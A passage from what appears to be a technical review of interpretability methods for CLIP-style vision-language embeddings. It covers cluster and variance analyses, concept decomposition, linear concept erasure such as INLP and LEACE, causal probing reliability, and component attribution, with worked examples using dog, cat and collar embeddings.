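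Later comparisons were also less favourable to SpLiCE on accuracy. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) reports 42.9% accuracy on ImageNet with SpLiCE's reconstructions, against 61.9% with the original CLIP embeddings and 48.0% with the paper's own method, GRACE. GRACE is designed to preserve the similarities between images rather than reproduce each embedding exactly. It starts from the image's similarity to every word, then selects words with a small trained network, so the final list depends on that network as well as on CLIP.

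Some of the words clearly correspond to something in the images. SpLiCE gave "lilac flowers" a high weight for monarch butterflies, and Bhalla and colleagues confirmed that nearly half of the monarch photographs in ImageNet's validation set contain purple flowers. When they set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in portraits, zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. These words therefore carry much of the information about glasses in SpLiCE's copy of the embedding, but CLIP normally computes its scores from the original.

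Other words are harder to take literally. In GRACE's decompositions, the strongest concept for rickshaws was "tokyo", and "casio g" appeared for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues interpret these as associations in the model, such as one between an object and a place. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) uses longer descriptions and lists those of drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers together. They may all involve thin, straight objects, though none of the descriptions mentions that shape.

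The vocabulary also limits which concepts can appear in a decomposition. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out sexual and other unsafe captions before choosing their words, but *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found directions in CLIP for nudity and violence. A method without words for these must omit them or describe them with other words. A large vocabulary creates the opposite problem. With 15,000 words and an embedding of 512 numbers, many combinations of words rebuild the same vector, and the method chooses between them by favouring short lists. If "casio g" and "clock" fit an image almost equally well, a small change in the image or the vocabulary can swap one for the other. To tell whether "casio g" refers to the brand or to digital displays in general, we need labelled photographs of both, which is the kind of data a linear probe requires.

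## Why the property that dominates the clusters need not drive the output

A cluster score and a linear probe both describe features without involving the system that turns those features into an answer. That system may give no weight to the property that forms the clearest clusters.

### One set of embeddings, two readouts

Suppose an encoder gives each photo in a family's library an object coordinate and a collar coordinate. The object coordinate is 3 for a dog and -3 for a cat. The collar coordinate is 0.3 if the animal wears a collar and -0.3 if it doesn't. Half the dogs and half the cats wear collars. Both coordinates also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

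Because of the noise, two photos that agree in both properties are about 0.09 apart on average. Photos that differ only in the collar are 0.60 apart, those that differ only in the object 6.00, and those that differ in both 6.03. In the silhouette scores below, $a$ is a photo's mean distance to its own group and $b$ its mean distance to the other:

| Grouping | $a$ | $b$ | Silhouette, $(b-a)/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
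| By object | (0.09 + 0.60)/2 = 0.35 | (6.00 + 6.03)/2 = 6.02 | 0.94 |
| By collar | (0.09 + 6.00)/2 = 3.04 | (0.60 + 6.03)/2 = 3.32 | 0.08 |

K-means with two centres would split the photos into dogs and cats, and knowing a photo's cluster wouldn't help anyone guess whether the animal wears a collar. A linear probe, however, can read the collar almost perfectly. It only has to check whether the collar coordinate is positive, and it makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 0.3, or six standard deviations, which happens about once in a billion photos. (Dividing each embedding by its length, as CLIP does, would barely change the silhouettes, to 0.95 and 0.09.)

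Two readouts could take these features as input. The object readout outputs "dog" or "cat" from the sign of the object coordinate and gives the collar coordinate a weight of zero. The collar readout uses the sign of the collar coordinate and gives the object coordinate a weight of zero. Because the features are the same, every plot, cluster score and probe result is the same for both readouts, although they use different properties.

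Setting the collar coordinate to 0 in every photo leaves the object readout's answers unchanged. The collar readout now gives every photo a score of 0, so it does no better than chance, and its accuracy drops from almost 100% to 50%. The silhouette by object rises from 0.94 to 0.99, so the clusters look slightly better even though the edit has made the collar readout useless.

Many readouts will give some weight to both coordinates. If the weights are $w_1$ for the object and $w_2$ for the collar, changing the object shifts the score by $6w_1$ and changing the collar shifts it by $0.6w_2$. The collar has the larger effect once its weight is more than ten times the object's. For any linear readout with weight vector $w$, the variance of the score is

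$$\text{Var}(w \cdot x) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(w \cdot v_k)^2$$

where the $v_k$ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions that PCA finds, and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along $v_k$. The features alone determine $\lambda_k$ and $v_k$, while $w$ belongs to the readout. Clusters in the whole embedding tend to follow the directions with large $\lambda_k$, but such a direction adds nothing to the score if $w \cdot v_k$ is zero. In the example, the object accounts for 99% of the features' variance and the collar for 1%, and the collar readout gives no weight to the 99%.

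In a CLIP-style model, $w$ comes from the captions. The captions "a dog with a collar" and "a dog without a collar" both mention a dog, so much of the object part may cancel in the difference between their embeddings. Suppose this difference has a component of 0.3 along the collar direction, and that adding a collar moves the image embedding by 0.05 in the same direction. That shift would be hard to see in a plot of dogs and cats, but with $\tau = 0.01$ it changes the margin by $0.05 \times 0.3/0.01 = 1.5$, which multiplies the odds for "with a collar" by about 4.5.

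### The same outputs from opposite clusters

We can also change the clusters without changing the outputs. If we divide the object coordinate by 100 and multiply the object readout's weight by 100, both readouts still give exactly the same score for every photo, but the silhouette is now about 0.05 by object and 0.88 by collar. Anyone who judged importance by the clusters would now reach the opposite conclusion, even though the system behaves the same.

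Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study this freedom in networks with two linear layers. If the layers have weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, then for any invertible matrix $Q$

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

so the network can transform its hidden features by $Q$ and undo the change in the next layer. Braun and colleagues use the freedom in these networks to arrange the hidden vectors of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, while the network still places every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories.

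Training may limit how far the clusters can differ from what drives the output. A readout weight of 100 also multiplies any error in the object coordinate by 100, so a small disturbance in the encoder's weights could change the answer. Braun and colleagues prove that linear networks that are as robust as possible to noise in their weights must have features whose similarities reflect the task. Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data requires this. Their simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same pattern.

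CLIP's score also limits how much a readout can amplify a weak property. The difference between two unit-length caption embeddings has length at most 2, and $1/\tau$ is at most 100, so a shift of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ in the image embedding can change the margin between two captions by at most $200\lVert\delta\rVert$. If the collar moved the embedding by only 0.001, the margin between any two captions would change by at most 0.2. The weights of a probe or a language model have no such fixed limit.

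### An easy and a hard property in trained networks

These examples show what is possible, but in trained networks, the properties that matter most for the output might still account for most of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks to compute several properties at once. Each property had its own output and was statistically independent of the others, so all mattered equally for the task.

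In the basic experiment, the input was a list of zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, which the network could copy. The hard property was whether an odd number of four other entries were 1, which no linear rule can compute from the input. The remaining entries were noise. After training, the network predicted both properties perfectly on new inputs.

Lampinen and colleagues then looked at the last hidden layer, from which a linear readout produces both answers. For each property, they regressed the features on its value and measured how much of the features' variance it explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this network, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy property exactly, with no visible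 trace of the hard one.

They checked that the network used what the regressions had found. They took the average difference between the features with and without a property, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This could flip the network's answers about that property for every input without changing its answers about the other property. The hard property needed a smaller shift because its two values were closer together in the features. Only an extremely large shift along the hard property's direction also affected answers about the easy one.

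Part of the gap in variance came from the order in which the network learned the two properties. It learned the easy one almost at once, and that property's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the easy property first changed little. When the researchers trained on the hard property first, the hard property started with more variance. The easy property overtook it soon after they added it to the training, but the final gap was smaller than before.

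The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a hard property in many ways. It may represent intermediate steps, such as whether particular pairs of entries match, that a regression on the final yes or no doesn't capture. So Lampinen and colleagues also measured the variance explained by all sixteen combinations of the four relevant entries. A large gap remained with this measure alone, but it disappeared when the network was also trained on the hard property first. Properties present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network's outputs for both were perfectly accurate.

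The bias doesn't always favour the easiest property. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In plain convolutional networks, colour accounted for the most variance and was the easiest to learn. In ResNets, whose layers have shortcut connections, shape accounted for the most, even though these networks also learned colour first. When the images contained two more objects that the network had to ignore and each property had only two possible answers, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in the ResNets. In the networks with list inputs, combining two common training settings, the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (which randomly switches off units), produced a slight bias towards the hard property. An analyst therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the strongest property is the easiest one.

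All of these networks were small, and none learned from images paired with captions. The experiment can't be repeated directly in CLIP because nobody knows the full list of properties or how much each one should matter. The results still show that ordinary training can produce a tenfold difference in variance between two properties that a network uses equally well.

Lampinen and colleagues also give a reason why dominant properties often do affect behaviour. They trained new classifiers on the features of finished networks, using labels that the easy and the hard property predicted equally well. The classifiers relied much more on the easy property when both were highly predictive, but about equally on each when both were only weakly predictive. A language model trained to use a frozen encoder's features might develop a similar bias. If animal and collar always occurred together in its training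 data, it would be more likely to use the larger coordinate. The clusters can then suggest which property to test first, but the bias depends on the training data as well as the features.

### Principal components and similarity analysis

The 2025 paper argues that many common analyses treat variance as a measure of importance, most clearly when they keep only the first few principal components. When the researchers kept only two components, the list network's answers were still perfect for the easy property but at chance for the hard one. Answers about the hard property improved only with at least four components. When the researchers instead removed the strongest components, answers about the easy property got worse first.

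Adding easy properties made the hard one harder to find. With one easy property, the hard one appeared along the third principal component, and each additional easy property moved it one component later. In t-SNE plots, both properties were clear when there was one easy property, but with four, the hard property would have been difficult to notice without already knowing the labels.

Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by measuring the distance between the features of every pair of inputs in each network, then correlating the two sets of distances. Large differences dominate the correlation. For the dogs and cats, ignoring the noise, distances in the full embedding have a correlation of 0.997 with distances along the object coordinate, but only about 0.05 with distances along the collar coordinate.

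The same happened with trained networks. A network that output both the easy and the hard property looked very similar to one that output only the easy property, and very different from one that output only the hard property. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same set of hard properties looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier properties of the same inputs. Switching to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

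Giving every direction equal weight, regardless of variance, would create a different bias. The final layer of the list network has two outputs, so at most two directions in its last hidden layer can affect them, and equal weighting would mostly add directions that have no effect. Lampinen and colleagues recommend causal interventions, but warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to detect. Researchers who choose what to change from a plot of the first two components may confirm that the easy property matters and never test the hard one.

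This argument weakens inferences from a missing cluster more than inferences from a visible one. The prominent clusters in these networks did correspond to a property the networks used, and the similarity to the easy-only network did reflect a shared computation, but the analyses missed the rest of the computation.

### Strong and weak directions in CLIP

Some strong components of CLIP-style models have little influence on which caption or image the model selects. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each embedding from six such models as a sum of a few learned components. Most components were active for both images and texts. A handful of very strong ones were active only for images or only for texts, and these explained much of the modality gap.

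When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all the components active for only images or only texts, the modality gap almost closed, but retrieval and zero-shot classification changed little. This makes sense if the image-only part of an embedding is perpendicular to the captions, because it then adds nothing to any similarity before rescaling. The removal did more harm in CLIP ViT-B/32, where their measure of lost retrieval performance was 0.125, than in five other models, where it was at most about 0.02. These results come from rebuilt embeddings, which lack 11 to 26% of the original variance.

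Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, studied the weak directions, those in which CLIP embeddings vary least. They computed how embeddings vary separately for images and captions, scaled both results to the same total variance, and averaged them. The variance per direction dropped sharply beyond a certain point, and 164 of the 768 directions in CLIP ViT-L/14 were below it. They removed those directions and tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the caption for the right class was among the five highest-scoring. As a control, they removed 164 randomly chosen directions instead, and repeated this 500 times.

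| Model | Directions removed | Original accuracy | Weakest removed | Random ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21 of 512 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 164 of 768 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 185 of 768 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 405 of 1,024 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

For this task, variance was a good guide to which directions could be removed with little effect. Removing the 164 lowest-variance directions lowered CLIP ViT-L/14's score by 0.1 points, while removing 164 random ones lowered it by 1.9. Because even random removal had a small effect, the 0.1-point drop would have been weak evidence without that comparison.

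The removed directions also seem to carry little of the variation within single ImageNet classes, where images differ in pose, background and lighting. In CLIP ViT-L/14, the 164 directions along which features vary least within a class overlapped with the removed ones by more than 90% on average, compared with about 21% for two random sets of that size.

### Weak and weakest

This finding can be reconciled with the experiments on easy and hard properties because the two concern very different amounts of variance. The CLIP study's cutoff was about $10^{-3.6}$, or 0.025%, of the total variance per direction, so the 164 removed directions together held at most about 4%. The hard property in the list network explained about 5% by itself and lay along the third principal component. The collar accounts for 1%, forty times the cutoff. Both properties are weak compared with the dominant one, but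 the procedure used on CLIP would have kept them.

*LiteEmbed* (2026) gives an example of such a property in CLIP's caption embeddings. The first principal component separated broad categories, such as a cat breed from a type of car, while the fourth separated cat breeds such as Maine Coon and Bengal. The fourth component ranks high among several hundred, but a plot of the first two would leave it out.

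So a direction can be too weak to form visible clusters and still affect the output, while directions far weaker than that may contribute almost nothing on a given test. How far down the influence extends depends on the readout and on the images. The CLIP study tested one set of readouts, the captions for ImageNet's thousand classes. If $V$ is a matrix whose columns are the removed directions, the removal changes the margin between captions $a$ and $b$ by

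$$-\frac{(V^\top x)\cdot\big(V^\top(t_a - t_b)\big)}{\tau}$$

before the embeddings are rescaled to length 1. This is small for every pair of classes whose captions hardly differ along the removed directions. Captions about collars, artistic style or the weather may differ along them more, and the ImageNet result gives no information about those captions.

The choice of images also favoured ImageNet. Grzywaczewski and colleagues estimated the variance of the image embeddings from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and about 250,000 captioned web images from LAION, then tested the result on ImageNet classes. A property that rarely occurs in those images has little variance there, however important it is when it does occur. If only one photo in a hundred showed a dog or cat and the collar coordinate were zero in all the others, the collar's share of the variance would fall from 1% to about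 0.01%, below the cutoff.

Something like this may have happened in the study. When the researchers estimated image variance from ImageNet alone, the images with the largest components along the "noise" directions included many from Marvel films. Grzywaczewski and colleagues suggest this is because the films came out after ImageNet, which made their images unusual by that estimate. When they used LAION images instead, the strongest examples included no Marvel images and were mostly placeholders for missing pictures. Whether a direction counts as noise therefore depends partly on which images are used to estimate the variance.

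The study's other test doesn't fill this gap. After the removal, the similarity between LAION images and their own captions rose slightly, by about 0.0009 on average for CLIP ViT-L/14. Without knowing how similarity changed for mismatched captions, we can't tell whether the removal makes the right caption easier to pick out.

An average over many images can also hide a large effect on some of them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* rebuilt embeddings from 50 components and tested them on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The rebuilt embeddings had similar average accuracy to the originals. Removing the components related to the background improved accuracy by 22.6% on the group where the model did worst.

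To find out whether the 164 directions matter for collars, researchers would have to repeat the removal using photos of the same animals with and without a collar, and captions that differ only in the collar.

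## Changing the features or the image and watching the output

An intervention can change either the image or the features. For instance, we can paint out a dog's collar in the image, or remove the feature direction along which photos with and without collars differ. For a dual encoder, we can calculate the effect of a feature edit before running it.

### Removing one direction from an embedding

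Let $z$ be an image embedding of length 1 and $v$ a direction of length 1, such as the axis between two class clusters. Removing $v$ from the embedding gives

$$z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

and the margin between captions $t_1$ and $t_2$ becomes

$$\frac{z' \cdot (t_1 - t_2)}{\tau} = \frac{z \cdot (t_1 - t_2)}{\tau} - \frac{(v \cdot z)\,\big(v \cdot (t_1 - t_2)\big)}{\tau}$$

Suppose $v \cdot z$ is 0.2, $v \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$ is 0.05 and $1/\tau$ is 100. The margin then falls by $0.2 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 1$, which divides the odds for the first caption by about 2.7. The answer changes if the original margin was 0.8, but not if it was 3. Rescaling $z'$ to length 1 divides the new margin by $\sqrt{1 - 0.2^2} \approx 0.98$, which can't change its sign.

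If the cluster axis is at right angles to $t_1 - t_2$, the last term is zero, so removing the axis can change the model's confidence but not its choice. If $v \cdot z = 0.8$, the shortened embedding has length 0.6, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the margin by 1.67 and the model becomes more confident in the same answer. Someone who looked only at the confidence might wrongly conclude that the choice depended on $v$.

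The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Because of the narrow cone, almost every image might have a component of about 0.18 along $v$, whatever it shows. Setting the component to 0 would then mostly remove something all images share. Setting it to the average, 0.18, lowers the margin by only $0.02 \times 0.05 \times 100 = 0.1$. Both edits could be called "removing $v$", but the first lowers the margin ten times as much.

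### From repeated projection to LEACE

Researchers have to estimate a concept's direction from labelled examples. Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this in 2020. They train a linear classifier to predict the concept, remove the classifier's weight direction from all the features, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat.

One round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose photos with and without a collar differ on average by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the second coordinate is twice as noisy as the first. A good classifier gives the second coordinate a quarter of the weight of the first, so its direction is $(4, 1)$, while the averages differ along $(1, 1)$. Removing the classifier's direction leaves about half of the difference between the averages, which the next classifier can use.

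Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that this search is unnecessary. They proved that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept from the features exactly when all its classes have the same average feature vector. One direction of the proof uses the fact that the usual losses for training classifiers are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's average vector. If all the averages are the same, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than the best one that ignores the features.

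Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages coincide in one step:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - m)$$

Here $m$ is the mean feature vector. The matrix $W$ "whitens" the features, which means it removes the correlations between them and gives every direction the same variance. The matrix $P$ then keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along directions correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from $x$.

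For a concept with two values, we can check the guarantee directly. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of the photos with and without a collar, and let $\Delta = m_1 - m_0$. The covariance between the features and the label points along $\Delta$, so if the features' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - s(x)\,\Delta \qquad\qquad s(x) = \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - m)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}$$

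Every photo moves along $\Delta$ by an amount that depends on its score $s(x)$. The scores of the two averages differ by exactly 1, so

$$r(m_1) - r(m_0) = \Delta - 1 \cdot \Delta = 0$$

Other edits, such as simply removing the direction $\Delta$, also make the averages coincide. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change to the features.

Even with this guarantee, a nonlinear readout may recover the concept, as in the earlier example of four clusters at the corners of a square, where the "yes" and "no" pictures have the same average. A linear rule can sometimes do well too, if it isn't trained in the usual way. Suppose nine out of ten collar photos have the value 1 on some feature and the tenth has −9, while nine out of ten photos without a collar have −1 and the tenth has 9. Both averages are 0, yet the rule "positive means collar" is right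 90% of the time. With CLIP, rescaling the edited embeddings to length 1 can also make the averages differ again.

Equal averages over a whole dataset don't imply equal averages within each part of it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's features for short biographies and tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. Its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The share of a profession's members it recognised correctly typically differed between women and men by 0.198 before the erasure and 0.084 after. When they refitted the classifier on the erased features, the gap rose to 0.158. One possible reason is that the features of female and male nurses still differed, but differences in other professions cancelled this out in the overall averages.

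### Amnesic probing and its rerun

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021. They used INLP to remove a concept, such as a word's part of speech, from one layer of BERT, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. They found that a probe's accuracy at predicting a concept didn't generally track how much the output depended on that concept.

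The conclusion about any particular layer depends on how cleanly the method removes the concept, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with both methods. With 18 part-of-speech labels, they ran 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Even then, a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than the majority baseline. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. (Eighteen averages can differ along at most 17 independent directions.)

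With INLP, BERT's performance fell most when the researchers edited layer 6. With LEACE, the drop was small up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. INLP had removed nearly half of the space, so the large drop at layer 6 may come from losing other information that BERT uses there. The rerun included a control that removed 18 random dimensions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE, but INLP would need a control that removes 360 random dimensions.

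The correction changes the layer but not the original finding about probes. Part-of-speech probes work best on BERT layers earlier than layer 11, where LEACE had its greatest effect. A property can be easy to read from a layer long before it matters most to the output, or later layers may be able to reconstruct it from what remains after an early edit.

### Random removals and damage to other information

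Almost any edit to a network makes it somewhat worse, so an erasure needs a control that removes an equal number of random directions. Belrose and colleagues ran this control when they erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. The table gives each model's loss when predicting text, in bits per byte, so higher is worse. SAL is an older erasure method that can also equalise the averages but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only word frequencies.

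| Model | No edit | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing dimensions at random hardly mattered, so the loss from erasing parts of speech doesn't come only from having fewer dimensions. But SAL and LEACE target the same concept and give very different results. Belrose and colleagues point out that they would have overestimated the concept's effect if they had used only SAL.

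LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on the erased information. After LEACE erased part-of-speech information, Pythia 12B predicted text less accurately than a model using only word frequencies would. Losing parts of speech should not hurt predictions more than ignoring the context entirely, so some of the damage probably has another cause, such as later layers receiving features unlike any they received in training.

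Removing random directions is also a fairly lenient control. A random direction usually holds less variance than one along which classes differ, so removing it changes the features less. A stricter control would remove directions that are unrelated to the concept but hold as much variance as the erased ones.

Neither control helps when the concept is correlated with something else. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two verbs, where "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The features have one axis for grammatical number and another for the verb. If we remove the first axis, we can still determine the number from the verb, so a method that removes all information about number has to remove the verb as well. Similarly, if all the dogs in a dataset are on lawns and all the cats are on sofas, the difference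 between the average dog and cat features reflects both the animal and the setting. If erasing that difference changes the output, we can't tell which of them the system was using.

Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the concept part of one text's features with the rest of another's, which breaks the correlation. They then use the language model's word probabilities to measure how much information about the concept is left. Removing the directions found by LEACE eliminated 78% of the information about singular and plural in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2, while almost all the other information about the next word survived. For grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, it eliminated 57%. The average over all the concepts and models was 64%.

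The rest could come from correlated features or from a nonlinear encoding, and Guerner and colleagues couldn't determine which. Either way, an unchanged output after a LEACE edit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because some of the concept may remain.

### How reliable are the edits?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both incomplete removal and damage to other properties. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" and checked whether it preferred "locks" to "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the number of the noun just before the gap, "keys", was to be left unchanged.

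They judged each edit with separate probes, trained on different sentences from those used to design the edits. In these training sentences, the numbers of the two nouns were independent, so a probe for one couldn't rely on the other. Completeness is 1 when the probe for the target gives the intended result. For a removal, this means equal probabilities for singular and plural. For a switch from singular to plural, it means certainty that the subject is plural. Selectivity is 1 when the edit leaves the other probe's output unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) Reliability combines completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ into

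$$R = \frac{2\,C\,S}{C + S}$$

which is low if either of them is low. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | linear switch | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear switch | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

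AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the features to the other side of the boundary instead of flattening them onto it. After this edit, BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb fell from 98.6% to almost zero at most settings, as we would expect if it now treated "boy" as "boys". Nonlinear switches were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The removals were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

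Canby and colleagues suggest that removing information is itself the problem. An English noun is singular or plural, so no sentence produces features in which the subject has no number, and a probe trained on real sentences can't be relied on to classify such features. Features switched from singular to plural, or the reverse, at least correspond to a possible sentence.

The completeness score is also a stricter test than LEACE's guarantee, which concerns class averages. After a perfect LEACE edit, an existing probe could still favour "singular" for one sentence and "plural" for another, as long as these preferences were unrelated to the true number. Canby and colleagues would count this as incomplete. They didn't test LEACE, so the low scores for INLP and RLACE may not apply to it. For photographs, the results favour changing "collar" to "no collar" over trying to produce a dog embedding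 that indicates neither.

### Removing concepts from a copy of CLIP's score

Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, apply a removal test to image classification. Their method, EZPC, starts with the text embeddings of thousands of phrases such as "has feathers" and puts them in the columns of a matrix $A$. It then adjusts $A$ so that a new score gives nearly the same class probabilities as CLIP. If $x$ is an image embedding, $t$ a class embedding and $a_j$ column $j$ of $A$, the new score is

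$$f(x, t) = \sum_j (x \cdot a_j)(t \cdot a_j)$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept. The researchers deleted the ten largest terms for each of 5,000 images from a hundred ImageNet classes. The predicted class changed for 16.9% of the images, compared with 1.4% when they deleted ten random terms. They concluded that CLIP uses these concepts causally to make its decisions.

The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it changes only EZPC's score. CLIP's own score is $x \cdot t$, which contains no such terms, and the researchers didn't recompute it with anything removed. Deleting the largest terms of a sum lowers it by exactly their total. Ten random terms are only about 0.2% of the 4,751, so deleting them usually changes the sum very little. The contrast between 16.9% and 1.4% would appear for almost any way of writing the score as a sum of thousands of unequal parts, whether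 or not the parts meant anything.

EZPC also chose the same class as CLIP for only 72.4% of the images on the full ImageNet, compared with 92.9% in the hundred-class set. The names of the concepts are uncertain too. After training, a column's cosine similarity with its starting phrase averaged 0.65. Ozdemir and colleagues interpret this as preserved meaning, but two different phrases in the original vocabulary had an average similarity of 0.69. To establish that a column still stands for "has feathers", one would have to show that it is closer to that phrase than to the others.

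The calculation for a single direction gives a direct test on CLIP. We would remove $a_j$ from the image embedding, recompute the similarity to every caption, and compare the result with what happens when we remove other directions of equal size. The learned columns have an average similarity of 0.75 with each other, so removing one would also remove much of what it shares with the rest. To test the effect of feathers specifically, we would have to leave that shared part in place.

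### Attribution to components, and a red tint in skin photographs

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, do change CLIP's features. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rewrite the class token after the last transformer block as a sum of at most 64 active components, chosen from 30,000. They then asked how much CLIP's similarity $y$ between an image and a caption would fall if they set one component's activation $a_j$ to zero. Doing this separately for every component is slow, so they estimated the drop from the gradient:

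$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

They also worked out what this estimate measures. Leaving out some scaling factors, it is proportional to

$$a_j\,\big(\cos(v_j, t) - y\cos(v_j, x)\big)$$

where $v_j$ is the component's direction in the space shared with text. The second cosine is there because removing a component also changes the embedding's length. If $y$ is 0.27 and the component has a similarity of 0.5 with the whole image embedding, it supports the caption only if its similarity with the caption exceeds 0.135. A component with a similarity of 0.1 points towards the caption, yet removing it would raise the score. Rankings by the similarity between component and caption alone, a method known as the logit lens, miss this.

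To check the estimates, Dreyer and colleagues set components to zero one at a time, starting with the highest estimate, on images from 100 ImageNet classes. The output fell faster than with any of the five other orderings they tried, including the logit lens and a random order. When they started with every component at zero and restored the highest-ranked ones first, the output also recovered fastest. These tests confirm that the ranked components affect the score, but they don't check whether the names the researchers gave the components are accurate.

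Dreyer and colleagues' case study on skin cancer shows how to test the name given to a component. They trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a version of CLIP specialised in skin lesions. Two of the most influential components were active for photographs with a red or pink background tint. Both counted against melanoma, and they accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average.

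The researchers then added red to the photographs. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier now answered "not melanoma" more often, as expected from the components. The size of this effect would have been hard to predict from contributions of 4.9% and 2.8%, because a contribution is an average over ordinary photographs, whereas the edit shifted many photographs in the same direction. A small shift is enough to change the answer for photographs close to the decision boundary.

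Next, they trained a second classifier after adding random amounts of the red direction to the embeddings, which made that direction useless as a clue. The same reddening of the images lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points, compared with 20.6 for the first. Changing the features during training therefore protected the classifier against a change to the images, which is good evidence that the direction accounts for much of the tint's effect.

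It is less clear that the background is responsible. The researchers describe the edit as adding red to the image, which doesn't distinguish a red background from a red lesion, and some melanomas are pink or red. In the second classifier, one of the two components counted in favour of melanoma, and Dreyer and colleagues note that this would be valid if the component responded specifically to the lesion.

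### Masking groups of patches

Another way to intervene is to hide part of the image from the encoder. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, use clusters for this, although they are clusters of patches within one image and not class clusters. Their method, CCI, runs k-means on the patch features of a photograph and typically finds groups such as the animal, the grass and the sky. It then blocks one group at a time, so that the class token can't take in information from those patches, and measures how much the similarity to a caption falls. If blocking group $k$ lowers the similarity by $\Delta s_k$, the group's importance is

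$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}$$

A group of patches therefore gets a high weight because CLIP's output changes when they are blocked, not because they form a tidy cluster. K-means decides only which patches to block together. *Concept Regions Matter* uses seven groups, and its supplement reports that results were stable for 3 to 10 groups.

The paper describes blocking in every layer, but its supplement describes it only in the last transformer block. Patches exchange information in every layer, so by the last block the grass patches may already contain information about the dog. Blocking the dog's patches only in that block would then remove less of this information than the map suggests.

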